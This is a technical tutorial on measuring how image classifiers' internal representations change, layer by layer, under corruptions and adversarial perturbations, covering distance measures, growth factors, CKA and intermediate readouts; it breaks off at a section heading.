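# Measuring instability layer by layer in vision networks to find where processing breaks down

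## Layers, representations and the meaning of instability

An image classifier takes an image and returns a score for every label on a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute those scores in a sequence of layers, each applying a learned transformation to the previous layer's output. Small changes to the image, such as camera noise or heavy JPEG compression, can make such a network return the wrong label. Researchers study these failures by running the network on a clean image and a changed copy, saving each layer's output for both, and plotting the difference against depth.

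Two networks can lose the same accuracy on corrupted images for different reasons. In one, noise may obscure the edges and textures that the first filters respond to. In the other, those filters may work well enough, and the trouble may start just before classification. An engineer would repair the two networks differently, but couldn't tell from accuracy alone which repair each one needs.

### What an aggregate score leaves out

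The usual benchmark is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it from the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, by applying 15 kinds of corruption (noise, blur, weather and digital effects) at five severities each. For each kind, they summed a network's error rates over the five severities and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network used as the baseline. The mean of the 15 ratios, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a widely used network, scored 76.7, but its ratios varied considerably by corruption, with 57 for brightness changes and 89 for glass blur.

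Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, list the same mCE, 71.7, for two different networks: WideResNet-50-2, which has broader layers than ResNet-50, and a network trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. The wide network is more accurate on clean images, at 78.3% against 76.7%, so it probably lost more accuracy under corruption. (Hendrycks and Dietterich have a second metric, relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error for this reason.) The two networks score differently on other sets of corruptions, where lower scores are again better. The mixup network does better on ImageNet-C-bar, by 71.4 to 74.4. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes that set as perceptually different. The wide network does better on ImageNet-3DCC, which uses 3D geometry for realism, by 68.9 to 70.1. The two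 evidently fail in different ways, but Yang and colleagues did not compare them layer by layer.

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) raise a separate concern in *LAION-C*. Models trained on images from the web have probably already been trained on blur and JPEG artefacts, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect familiarity with these distortions. *LAION-C* uses stranger distortions instead, such as mosaics made of other pictures. It also reports error consistency, which measures, on a scale from −1 to 1, how much two observers make mistakes on the same images. This gives more detail than an average score, but two networks could err on exactly the same images and still go wrong at different depths. *The Shape of Noise* criticises aggregate metrics in general for not showing where networks go wrong, and proposes a layer-by-layer profile to complement them.

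### Two kinds of network

A convolutional network processes an image with filters, which are small grids of learned weights, often 3 by 3. Each filter slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position, producing a grid of results called a feature map. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the standard example, ResNet. Its stem applies 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels and then a pooling step, which together shrink a 224-by-224 image to maps of 56 by 56. Four stages follow, each a series of similar blocks. The maps shrink from stage to stage (56, 28, 14, then 7 positions across) while their number grows, from 64 to 512 in the 18-layer version. Average pooling then reduces each map to one number, and a classifier with a single layer of weights turns those 512 numbers into 1,000 label scores.

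A vision transformer first divides the image into patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), a 224-by-224 image becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A learned projection turns each patch into a vector, 768 numbers long in the Base model, and an added position embedding encodes the patch's location. The model also adds a class token, a vector that starts out the same for every image. The vectors then pass through 12, 24 or 32 blocks, depending on the model's size. Each block has an attention step, which mixes information between all the vectors, and a small network that processes each vector separately. The classifier, called the head, takes only the final class token as input. Because attention connects all the patches, a scratch in one corner of the image can affect every patch's vector in the first block, whereas in a convolutional network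 it reaches only nearby positions at first.

Both designs use residual connections. A residual connection adds a block's input to the result of its learned transformation: y = F(x) + x. If F returns zero, x goes through untouched. He and colleagues introduced these connections in ResNet because very deep networks without them trained badly, but the addition also matters for instability. If the input changes by Δx and the learned part by ΔF, the sum changes by Δx + ΔF. A disturbance therefore carries over into the next block by default, and the sum shrinks it only if ΔF points partly against it. (ResNet applies a further nonlinearity after the sum, which can also shrink the change.)

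A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations the network produces at that layer. In ResNet-18, this vector has 200,704 numbers after the first stage and 25,088 after the fourth, so raw distances at different depths of a ResNet are not directly comparable. ViT-Base keeps 197 vectors of 768 numbers throughout.

A representation can leave out details of the image, so different images can have nearly the same representation in a deep layer. In *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*, Badger (2022) started from random pixels and adjusted them until a chosen layer of ResNet-50 gave nearly the same representation as it gave for a photograph of a dalmatian. For early layers, the resulting image was an almost perfect copy of the photograph. From the third stage on, the image kept the dog's outline but had a different pattern of spots.

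### Corruptions and adversarial perturbations

A corruption is a change to an image, such as noise, blur, fog or compression, chosen without regard to the network. Yang and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a bicycle as a motorbike once the picture is degraded.

An adversarial perturbation is a small change computed to make a network err. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed such changes with the fast gradient sign method. They found the direction in which changing each pixel would raise the network's loss, then moved every pixel in its direction by the same tiny amount, ε. With ε at 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, they changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph from "panda" to "gibbon". *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reproduces the picture.

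They use simple arithmetic to explain why such small perturbations suffice. Take a unit that computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn. Random moves of the same size mostly cancel, so if the weights are roughly equal in size, the typical shift is only εm√n. For a 224-by-224 colour image, n is 150,528, which makes the random shift smaller by a factor of nearly 400. A deep network is more complicated than this single linear unit, but the example shows why a network that resists noise may not resist attack. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe this as the difference between average-case and worst-case performance. *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?* (2026) studies the range between the two, using a parameter that gradually moves perturbations from directionless noise towards the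 adversarial direction.

### Four things called instability

Instability mainly means how much a layer's representation changes when the input changes in a way that should not alter the label. In *A Few Large Shifts*, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) measure it by pairing each clean image with an attacked version and computing the change at every layer. They do the same with harmless transformations to find the range of change these produce at each layer. Without this reference, a large value is hard to interpret, because some layers may amplify any change. Across 12 combinations of dataset and model, the growth in the change from one layer to the next exceeded the bound set by harmless transformations at one or more layers in about 88% of attacked pairs and under 4% of harmless ones.

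Instability in this sense is not the same as error. *Cluster Paths* (2025) sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and follows an image from cluster to cluster. When the images were rotated by 10 degrees and scaled by the largest amount tested, agreement with the clean paths dropped to 78% while accuracy stayed at 92%. Rotating an object changes the direction of its edges, so a working network should presumably show some of that change. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a related effect at the output of models that handle images and text, where the answer could stay the same even though the distribution over the alternatives had shifted.

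Some researchers add noise to the activations inside the network instead of to the image. Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020), in *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied this as a defence against attacks and got the best results from noise layers tuned across the whole network. *The Shape of Noise* also tests noise injected at intermediate layers. Sensitivity to injected noise shows how the later layers handle a disturbance the researcher chose. That disturbance may not match what any real corruption produces at that depth, because the earlier layers would filter and reshape the corruption first.

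Instability can also mean how much a network changes when it is retrained. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one architecture five times on handwritten digits with different random seeds; four runs had a test error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%. We can learn little about the layers from these similar error rates, because two runs can hold similar information in different units. Comparing the layers requires a measure that doesn't depend on which unit does what. One such measure is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which scores how similarly two sets of representations arrange the same inputs, from 0 to 1.

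The predicted class can also change from one layer to the next while the image and the weights stay fixed. Intermediate layers do not output classes, so detecting this change requires a readout, which is a classifier applied to an intermediate layer. For a clean photograph of an apple, a readout might give "lemon" after block 6 and "apple" after block 9. The prediction changes in this case because the computation was unfinished at block 6, not because anything disturbed the network.

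### Early features, late decisions

An early rise in a depth profile is naturally read as a problem with the features, and a late rise as a problem with the decision. There are decent grounds for this, since the first filters of a convolutional network cover only a few pixels each, so they can respond to an edge or a patch of colour but hardly to a whole object, and only the last layer produces label scores. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traced the label "Granny Smith" through a ViT-Base and found detectors of round shapes by layer 6, round fruits by layer 8, and a feature specific to that apple at layer 9. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision*, compared 1,174 pretrained models and found that larger filters in the stem are associated with better resistance to Gaussian noise, as one would expect if noise does its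 damage early.

The division between early feature layers and late decision layers is still a working assumption. Training adjusts all the layers together to reduce a single loss, and it doesn't set a depth where features end and the decision begins. The apple example covers one class in one model, and the stem result is a correlation across whole networks. In Badger's dalmatian example, the original spots disappeared at the same stage in a trained ResNet-50 and in an untrained one, which has learned no decision, so some of what looks like abstraction comes with the architecture. Measurements are needed to tell whether the early and late labels suit transformers as well as convolutional networks.

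*Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (Turnbull and Čevora, 2023) gives a finer division of where instability can arise: the input space, the features, and the mapping from features to output. The paper is about labels that flip when the image changes slightly, but the division also applies to representations.

- In the input space, a classifier has to divide a continuous range of images among a finite number of labels. There must be boundaries, and some images lie arbitrarily close to them whatever the layers do. Turnbull and Čevora argue that these regions take up a vanishing share of the space as resolution grows. That is some comfort against random noise and much less against an attacker who searches for them, which is why they also suggest limiting how often outsiders can query a system.
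- Features cause trouble when they are "entangled", meaning that the regions where two features respond most strongly lie close together, so that a small step switches from one to the other.
- In the mapping to the output, class probabilities can change steeply near a boundary, and a modest change in the features then produces a new label.

The support for this account is mathematical argument and a two-dimensional toy example, so I would treat it as a list of suspects.

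It is hard to attribute instability to either the features or the mapping. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of CNNs Layer by Layer* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) starts from a framework that rates a feature extractor by the smallest perturbation that makes two different images produce identical features. Any extractor that keeps all images distinct counts as perfectly robust, because later layers could in principle undo whatever it did. Intermediate layers of convolutional networks usually hold far more numbers than the image (802,816 after the first stage of ResNet-50, against 150,528 pixel values), so the framework yields no information about them. Wang and Cullina therefore project the features randomly onto fewer dimensions before measuring. A depth profile has a similar problem, because later layers may cancel a large change at one layer.

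### The procedure in order

Getting from a pair of tied scores to a repair takes seven steps.

1. Perturb the clean images with a corruption or an attack of known strength, and prepare harmless transformations for the benign reference.
2. Record the activations for the clean and changed versions at a series of recording points, such as the end of each block.
3. Measure the change at each point, usually relative to the length of the clean representation.
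4. Plot the values in order of depth. The result is the depth profile.
5. Check that its shape does not come from the measure, the choice of recording points or a coding mistake.
6. Intervene on the suspect layer. In activation patching, for example, the researcher replaces its activations with those from the clean image and observes whether the correct label returns.
7. Repair the part of the network that the intervention implicates, or monitor it in use, and then measure again.

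## Measuring change layer by layer

In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) measured a depth profile for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. They attacked the 9,267 test images the network had classified correctly and saved activations at ten points between the input and the predicted label. At each point, they divided the distance between each image's clean and attacked activations by a typical distance for that point, then plotted the distribution of these ratios over images.

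This takes little code, but the researcher has to decide how to change the images, where to save the activations and how to turn two vectors into one number. These decisions can change which layer has the largest jump in the profile.

### Choosing the perturbations

The perturbation should not change the correct label, since the network should respond if it does. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) counts common corruptions as safe in this sense even when they change the pixel values a lot, and Yang and colleagues make the same assumption. This assumption holds for most images, but a random crop can cut out the object and heavy blur can erase a small bird. At higher strengths, it's worth checking a sample and dropping the images that a person could no longer label.

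The perturbation should also be applied at several strengths. In *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie*, Sabour, Khasahmadi and Zhao (2026) ran a vision transformer on 15 corruptions at five severities each and paired every corrupted image with its clean original. For each of the 75 conditions, they averaged the relative change over all depths and compared it with the error rate. The correlation was 0.73 on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, and 0.78 on ImageNet-C. Part of this correlation is trivial, because more severe corruption increases both relative change and error. After they subtracted the average for each severity, the correlations fell to 0.63 and 0.53. So relative change is somewhat related to error beyond the effect of severity, at least in this model, but an average over all depths can't show which layer matters. The estimates are also imprecise.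 Because the five severities of one corruption are not independent, Sabour and colleagues resampled whole corruption types, and the 95% interval for ImageNet-C ran from 0.19 to 0.77.

Measuring at several strengths also shows whether the profile keeps its shape. For a very small perturbation, a network is almost linear, so doubling the perturbation roughly doubles the change at every layer. For larger perturbations, the change is no longer proportional, and growth factors measured at one strength may not apply at another.

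Adversarial perturbations need two more precautions, one about which images to keep and one about file formats. Steinberg and Munro kept only successful attacks, which left 7,710 images for the fast gradient sign method and all 9,267 for the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a minimal change. Their plots can't show whether failed attacks look different inside the network, but plotting successful and failed attacks separately would. Steinberg and Munro also did not round the Carlini–Wagner images to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file, because rounding would have essentially undone the attack.

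### Running the pairs

1. Resize and crop the clean image first, then perturb it, so that the two copies line up pixel for pixel.
2. Switch the network to inference mode. In training mode, some layers drop activations at random or use averages over the current batch, and an image's representation then depends on more than the image.
3. Run both copies and compute the distances at each recording point straight away. The output of a ResNet-50's first stage takes up about 3.2 megabytes per image at standard precision, so saving that one layer for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about 160 gigabytes.
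4. Run the clean image a second time as if it were the changed copy. The profile should be zero everywhere, apart from rounding. If it isn't, something other than the perturbation differs between the runs.
5. Keep the values for each image, along with the predicted labels, and average them only at the end.

### Where to save the activations

All recording points should be of the same kind. In Steinberg and Munro's plots, the normalized distance mostly rose with depth but dropped at the eighth point. They note that this point directly follows a linear layer, while most of the earlier ones follow a convolution and a step that sets negative values to zero. It's hard to know whether the drop comes from the network or from the change in the kind of recording point.

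The measured change can depend on whether it is taken before or after normalization. A vision transformer applies layer normalization to each vector before the attention step and again before the small network that follows, bringing the vector's values to a standard mean and spread. If a corruption shrinks a vector by 10% without turning it, the relative change is 0.10 before normalization and practically zero after it. Either measurement is reasonable, because the residual connection carries the unnormalized vector forward and the attention step uses the normalized one, but one profile shouldn't mix them.

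Convolutional networks mostly use batch normalization, which at inference multiplies each feature map by a fixed number and adds another. The added number cancels in the difference between the changed and clean activations, but it still affects the length of the clean vector and therefore the relative change.

In a residual block, one can save the output of the learned part, F(x), or the sum F(x) + x. The sum is usually better because the next block receives it. If F(x) has length 5 and x has length 100, then F(x) can change by its entire length and move the sum by only about 5%. A profile of F(x) alone would show a large spike for this small change. Steinberg and Munro recorded after the additions, where there were any.

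For vision transformers, change can also be measured in the class token or in the vectors for the image patches, and plotting both takes little extra work. The class token starts out identical for every image, so its change before the first block is exactly zero, and computing the first growth factor would mean dividing by zero. The patch vectors change from the start, but if the head uses only the class token, a change in them after the last block can't affect the prediction. Sabour and colleagues left out the class token and averaged the patch vectors after each block.

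Pooling, or averaging over positions, can make noise look much milder than fog even when each patch changes equally. If noise moves 196 patch vectors by the same amount in independent random directions, the changes mostly cancel, and the average moves only about a fourteenth as far as each patch. If fog moves them all by that amount in the same direction, the average moves as far as each patch does. Comparing full maps position by position can instead exaggerate the effect of crops and flips, because the features may be intact but in new positions. In a ResNet, the classifier takes pooled values as input, but the earlier stages pass on full maps, so full maps are the natural choice for those stages unless the transformation moves things around.

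### Distances between two representations

Let z_k(x) and z_k(x′) be the representations of the clean image x and its changed copy x′ at recording point k, and let D_k be the number of values in each representation. The difference between the representations is Δ_k = z_k(x′) − z_k(x).

The Euclidean distance is the length of this difference:

‖Δ_k‖ = the square root of the sum of the squared differences

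The raw distance depends on how many activations a layer has and how large they usually are. If every activation moved by the same amount, a layer of 65,536 activations would show about 11 times the distance of a layer of 512. Steinberg and Munro's network had layers of both sizes, so a plot of raw distances would have reflected its architecture more than its stability.

Relative change divides by the length of the clean representation:

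relative change = ‖Δ_k‖ / ‖z_k(x)‖

The number of activations affects both the length of the change and the length of the clean vector, so it largely cancels out in their ratio. The ratio doesn't show the direction of the change, so a vector that grew by 20% and one that moved sideways by the same distance get the same score. The ratio also depends on where zero lies. If a layer adds a large constant to all its activations, the clean vector gets longer and the relative change gets smaller, although the distance between the two images' activations stays the same. To average over images, Sabour and colleagues divided the mean change by the mean clean length. Averaging the ratios of single images instead gives more weight to images with short clean vectors, so the caption should state which method was used.

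A second way to correct for scale is to divide by the distance between unrelated images. A value of 1 then means the perturbation moved the image about as far as replacing it with another would. Steinberg and Munro averaged over all pairs of their 9,267 clean images, nearly 43 million pairs at each point, though a random sample of pairs would probably be enough. An added constant has no effect here, because it shifts all the images equally. Because the divisor is an average, it leaves out some variation in these distances. In *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space* (2026), which tested networks on images from The Cancer Genome Atlas and a second dataset, the distance to a random image had a variance about as large as its mean.

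*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) instead divides by a median distance between clean points. It first compresses the representations to three dimensions, so its values aren't comparable with those from full activations. It also measures how often a perturbed image still has its own clean version among its ten nearest clean neighbours. This fraction needs no correction for scale, but it doesn't detect movement too small to change the neighbours.

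Cosine distance looks only at direction:

cosine distance = 1 − (z_k(x) · z_k(x′)) / (‖z_k(x)‖ ‖z_k(x′)‖)

The dot stands for the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. If a corruption only makes a vector longer or shorter, the cosine distance stays at zero. Steinberg and Munro found similar patterns with cosine and Euclidean distance, but the average cosine values were lower at every point except the last. They suggest the reason is that cosine distance ignores differences in length. Squaring probably also contributes, because for two vectors of length 1, the cosine distance is half the square of the Euclidean distance, and squaring a number below 1 makes it smaller. A cosine profile therefore looks flatter at small changes and steeper at large ones, even if it contains the same information.

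The last of these measures is the one that Yun and colleagues used, a squared change divided by the number of dimensions:

d_k = ‖Δ_k‖² / D_k

This is the average squared change per activation. It corrects for the number of activations but not for their usual size. If all of a layer's activations were ten times larger, the same relative change would make d_k a hundred times larger.

### Growth from one point to the next

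Any of these distances can give a growth factor. For the squared measure it is

A_k = d_(k+1) / d_k

Yun and colleagues add a small constant, 0.0001, to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. This usually makes no difference, but it can at the input. If an attack changes every pixel by one level out of 255, then d_0 is about 0.000015 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the constant makes the first growth factor 7.5 times smaller.

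Yang and colleagues divide the change in each feature by the change in the input image, ‖Δ_k‖ / ‖x′ − x‖, at every depth. This gain is useful for comparing corruptions that alter the pixels by different amounts, but it is cumulative, so a jump in the second layer also raises the gain at all later layers. With a growth factor, the jump appears at only one transition, which makes it the better guide to where the change grew.

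The following example is invented. A network has four recording points, and a perturbation produces these values:

| Recording point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, D_k | 1000 | 500 | 100 | 10 |
| Length of clean representation | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Length of change | 10 | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Relative change | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Squared change per dimension, d_k | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.60 |

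The growth factors between the points are:

| Measure of change | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw distance | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Relative change | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Squared change per dimension | 2.0 | 3.2 | 5.6 |

With raw distance, the network appears to damp the perturbation gradually. With relative change, the first two transitions look equally bad and the last one looks best. With the squared measure, the last one is clearly the worst.

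The two measures disagree because they divide by different quantities. From point 3 to point 4, the change shrinks to 0.75 of its length and the clean representation to half, so the relative change grows by a factor of 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. The number of dimensions falls to a tenth, so the squared measure grows by a factor of 0.75² × 10 = 5.6. Most of that increase comes from the layer being narrower, which is part of the network's design and would have the same effect on any perturbation. Taking square roots wouldn't help, because the last transition would still come out worst, at about 2.4.

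Which row to use depends on the question. If the classifier depends on the overall pattern at point 4, a change of 60% is serious whatever caused it. The raw ratios measure whether each transition stretches distances, and none of them is above 1.

### What the ratio shows about a layer's Lipschitz constant

The raw ratio is related to the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz constant L on a region if, for any two points in that region, the distance between their outputs is at most L times the distance between the points. A part of the network with a small constant cannot amplify any disturbance much.

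Take the part of the network that turns z_k into z_(k+1), and suppose L is a Lipschitz constant for it on a region containing both the clean and the changed representation. Then by definition

‖Δ_(k+1)‖ ≤ L ‖Δ_k‖

and, if the change at point k is not zero, dividing by it gives

‖Δ_(k+1)‖ / ‖Δ_k‖ ≤ L

So L must be at least as large as the observed ratio. It may be much larger, because another pair in the region may spread further apart. A high ratio therefore proves that the layer can amplify a perturbation, but a low ratio doesn't rule this out. In the example, the constants of the three transitions are at least 1.0, 0.8 and 0.75, but the network could still amplify a different perturbation tenfold.

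The squared measure needs to be converted first because A_k includes the dimensions. Yun and colleagues show that the square root of A_k × D_(k+1) / D_k is a valid lower bound. For the last transition in the example, that is the square root of 5.625 × 10 / 100, which is again 0.75. Their small constant only lowers the value, so the bound still holds. The distance shrank in this transition even though A_k is about 5.6, so A_k should not be read as the factor by which a layer multiplies distances.

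The argument also requires that z_(k+1) depend only on z_k, and several convenient recording choices violate this. The output of a residual block's learned part isn't enough to compute the next block, which also needs the skipped input. The current class token isn't enough to compute the next one, because attention also brings in the patch vectors. With pooled vectors, two patches may change in opposite directions and leave their average unchanged, and the next block may then turn this into a change in the average. The ratio would be infinite even though no layer is unusually sensitive. Growth factors from such points can still be useful to plot, but they don't bound a Lipschitz constant.

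### Comparing whole sets of images with CKA

The measures so far compare one image with its perturbed copy, while CKA compares how a whole set of images is arranged before and after the perturbation.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing layers and networks. To use it for a depth profile, put the clean representations of n images at one recording point into a matrix X, one row per image, and the corrupted representations into a matrix Y. *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* (2026) does this for brain-scan encoders, keeping the matched images in the same order, which is essential. Then center both matrices by subtracting each column's mean. The linear version of the score is

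CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is easier to understand through two tables. XXᵀ is a table with a row and a column for every image, and each cell holds the inner product of two images' clean representations. YYᵀ is the same table for the corrupted images. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), a survey, describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between the two centered tables. A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional.

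CKA is undefined for a single image. Centering subtracts the mean, and with one image the mean is the image itself, so both similarity matrices become zero and the formula gives 0/0. With two images, centering always makes them exact opposites, so the two matrices are proportional and the score is 1 whatever the corruption did. Lemarchant, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers*, wanted to detect attacks on single images, but because of this limit they used batches of four and averaged the results over many random batches. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) describes a variant that scores each image separately but still takes the whole set as input.

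Like the raw ratio, CKA misses some changes, because it stays the same if all the corrupted representations rotate together or grow by a common factor. Kornblith and colleagues wanted these invariances so that they could compare separately trained networks. They didn't want the score to ignore every invertible linear transformation, as some older measures do, because such measures generally can't distinguish between representations once a layer has at least as many activations as there are images. Early convolutional layers often do.

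Within one network, however, rotations matter. The next layer's weights are fixed, so if a corruption rotates all the representations, those weights will be applied to the wrong directions. Because CKA centers the representations, a corruption that adds the same vector to every one leaves CKA at exactly 1, yet it could push most of the images into the wrong class. A high CKA is therefore weak evidence of stability, but a low one shows that the corruption affected different images differently, which the average distance doesn't reveal. CKA also doesn't show whether the corrupted representations have collapsed onto fewer directions, so the brain-scan work adds a second score for that.

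CKA also has known faults, including a bias that *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) aims to correct. It is one of 24 such measures that Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) compare in *ReSi*. All 24 are defined on whole matrices, and the paper lists the preparation each needs. CKA needs only centering, but some others also need rescaling.

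### Building a benign reference

In the invented example, A_k was 5.6 at the last transition, but a transition into a ten-dimensional layer might give a value of 5 even for a slight crop.

Yun and colleagues used random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. For each transition they pooled the growth factors from all three and set the bound at

b_k = mean + 3 × standard deviation

They fixed the bounds before looking at any attacks, so the attacks couldn't influence what counts as normal. The quantity to plot is then A_k / b_k, where values above 1 lie outside the benign range. Suppose that in the example harmless transformations gave mean growth factors of 1.5, 1.6 and 4.5, with standard deviations of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The bounds are then 2.4, 2.8 and 6.3. Dividing the perturbation's growth factors of 2.0, 3.2 and 5.6 by these bounds gives 0.83, 1.14 and 0.89. Only the middle transition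 is out of range, and it wasn't the single worst by any earlier measure.

Setting the bound at three standard deviations is a convention. If growth factors followed a normal distribution, about one harmless value in 740 would exceed it. Ratios tend to have a long upper tail, so the true share is probably higher, though it cannot exceed 10% under any distribution. Each transition also adds its own chance of a false alarm. With eight independent transitions and normal values, about 1% of harmless pairs would exceed at least one bound, whereas the highest rate that Yun and colleagues list is 9%.

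Setting the threshold at a percentile avoids the assumption about the distribution. For their attack detector, Yun and colleagues sort n harmless scores and place the threshold at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable rate of false alarms. With 999 scores and a rate of 5%, this is the 950th smallest. The same rule would work for a depth profile if the score were each pair's largest A_k / b_k, which covers all the transitions at once. The harmless pairs used for the ranking should be different from those used to compute b_k, and the false alarm rate is only guaranteed to stay within α if later harmless images come from the same population.

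The choice of harmless transformations probably matters more than the formula. Yun and colleagues tested this for a score that combined the largest A_k with a measure of output instability. When they set the threshold on noise alone to give 5% false alarms, the score flagged 66% of crops and 54% of flips. When they pooled all three transformations, the false alarm rates were between 4% and 6%. A threshold set on crops alone caught more attacks than the pooled threshold (96% compared with 88%), but it also flagged more than a fifth of the flipped and noisy images. The experiment tested the combined score's threshold, not the bounds b_k, but bounds based on one transformation would presumably mislead in the same way.

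Harmless transformations can also have different effects in different fields. In *Transformation Behavior of Images in Latent Space*, flips and crops moved the representations less than colour changes did. In photographs of traffic lights, a colour change might not be harmless. The reference should therefore contain the variation expected in use, at realistic strengths. It should also use the same recording points and pooling as the perturbation under study, because the measured effect of a flip differs greatly between full maps and pooled vectors.

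The number of images matters less. In the same combined test, thresholds set from 100 harmless images gave an average false-alarm rate of 6.1%, with a standard deviation of 2.6 points across resamplings. With 500 images, the average was 5.0% and the standard deviation 1.2 points. Using 10,000 images left the average about the same and reduced the standard deviation to about half a point.

### What to report together

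Since the measures can disagree, it is safest to publish the number of dimensions, the length of the clean representation and the length of the change at every recording point. Readers can then calculate the growth factors under any of the normalizations and see, as in the example, whether a steep rise comes from a growing change or a shrinking denominator. If the profile uses d_k, it should also include the mean squared change, because squaring an average gives a different number from averaging the squares.

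Relative change is a good default for the main plot because it's easy to interpret and doesn't favour wide layers. The plot should include its range under harmless transformations at each depth, and a second panel can show the growth factors divided by their bounds. Cosine distance is a useful addition because it distinguishes changes in direction from changes in length. If relative change rises and cosine distance doesn't, the representation has mainly changed length, and a later normalization layer may remove the effect. CKA, reported with the number of images used, can also show whether the corruption shifted all the representations together or changed how they relate to one another.

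The plots should show the spread over images as well as the mean. Steinberg and Munro used violin plots, which show the full distribution at each point. A mean relative change of 0.3 could come from every image moving by 0.3, or from a tenth of the images moving by 3 while the rest stay still. Only the second case would be a reason to look for something special about the images that moved. Splitting the data by whether the predicted label changed helps for the same reason. If the images that kept their label show the same jump at the same layer as those that didn't, the jump alone can't explain the errors.

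The caption also needs to state the strength of the perturbation, whether the recording was made before or after the normalization layer, which tokens were included and any pooling. Without these details, two groups could publish profiles of the same network with different peaks, and readers couldn't tell why. When relative change and the squared measure both exceed their benign ranges at the same transition, that layer is a reasonable first candidate for an intervention. When only one does, it makes sense to check the dimensions and clean lengths before spending time on the layer.

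## Tracking when the prediction settles

A representation can move a long way without changing the predicted class. ResNet-50's classifier is a linear map from 2,048 pooled values to 1,000 label scores, so those values can move in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing any score. A much shorter move in another direction can swap the top two labels, so relative change can be larger for a harmless move than for one that changes the prediction.

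Readouts help tell the two cases apart. The researcher attaches a readout to every recording point, runs the clean and changed copies of an image through the network, and compares the two resulting sequences of labels with the depth profile.

### Reading a label from an intermediate layer

A linear probe is a single-layer classifier that researchers train on a network's saved activations while the network stays fixed. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) applied probes to a pretrained ResNet-50 and found that deeper features predicted the ImageNet classes better. A probe at one point in the second stage still misclassified 79% of the validation images.

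A probe that predicts 1,000 labels from the full output of ResNet-50's first stage would need about 803 million weights, roughly thirty times as many as the network itself. *When Do Models Actually Decide?*, a CVPR 2026 paper, avoids this by averaging each feature map to one number, which leaves 256 inputs at that stage. Averaging discards where in the image a feature occurred, so a probe may do badly because of the averaging rather than the layer. Probes also need labelled images. The CVPR paper used 35,000 for training, or about 35 per class, and another 15,000 for testing.

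In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) used nearest neighbours instead. They saved the activations of the whole training set at each layer. The readout for an image is the most common label among the 30 training images with the closest activations. This requires no training and works even on raw pixels, but storing a layer with 65,536 activations for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 takes about 13 gigabytes. The readout also depends on the distance measure, so a few activations with very large values can dominate the choice of neighbours.

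The logit lens needs no training or storage. Logits are the label scores before they are converted to probabilities, and the lens computes them early by applying the network's own classifier to an intermediate representation. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) passed the class token from each block of a ViT-Base directly to the classifier. The model normalizes the class token before classification, so the lens should include that step. The classifier can take the token from any block because its length stays the same throughout the network. In a ResNet-50, the four stages give 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 pooled values, and the classifier accepts only 2,048, so the lens works only on the last stage.

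The drawback is that the head is trained only on the final class token. An earlier block may encode the class in directions that the head ignores, and the lens then returns a wrong label even though a probe would find the right one. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) used the tuned lens, a refinement that first applies a learned linear transformation and offset to each layer's activations, and so requires training that the plain lens does not.

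A correct prediction from a linear probe shows that some linear classifier can pick out the class at that layer, while a correct prediction from the logit lens shows that the network's existing head would already choose it. It makes sense to fit either readout on clean images and apply it unchanged to both copies, because a probe trained on noisy images could learn to compensate for the noise and hide the effect being studied.

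### Prediction depth and the decision layer

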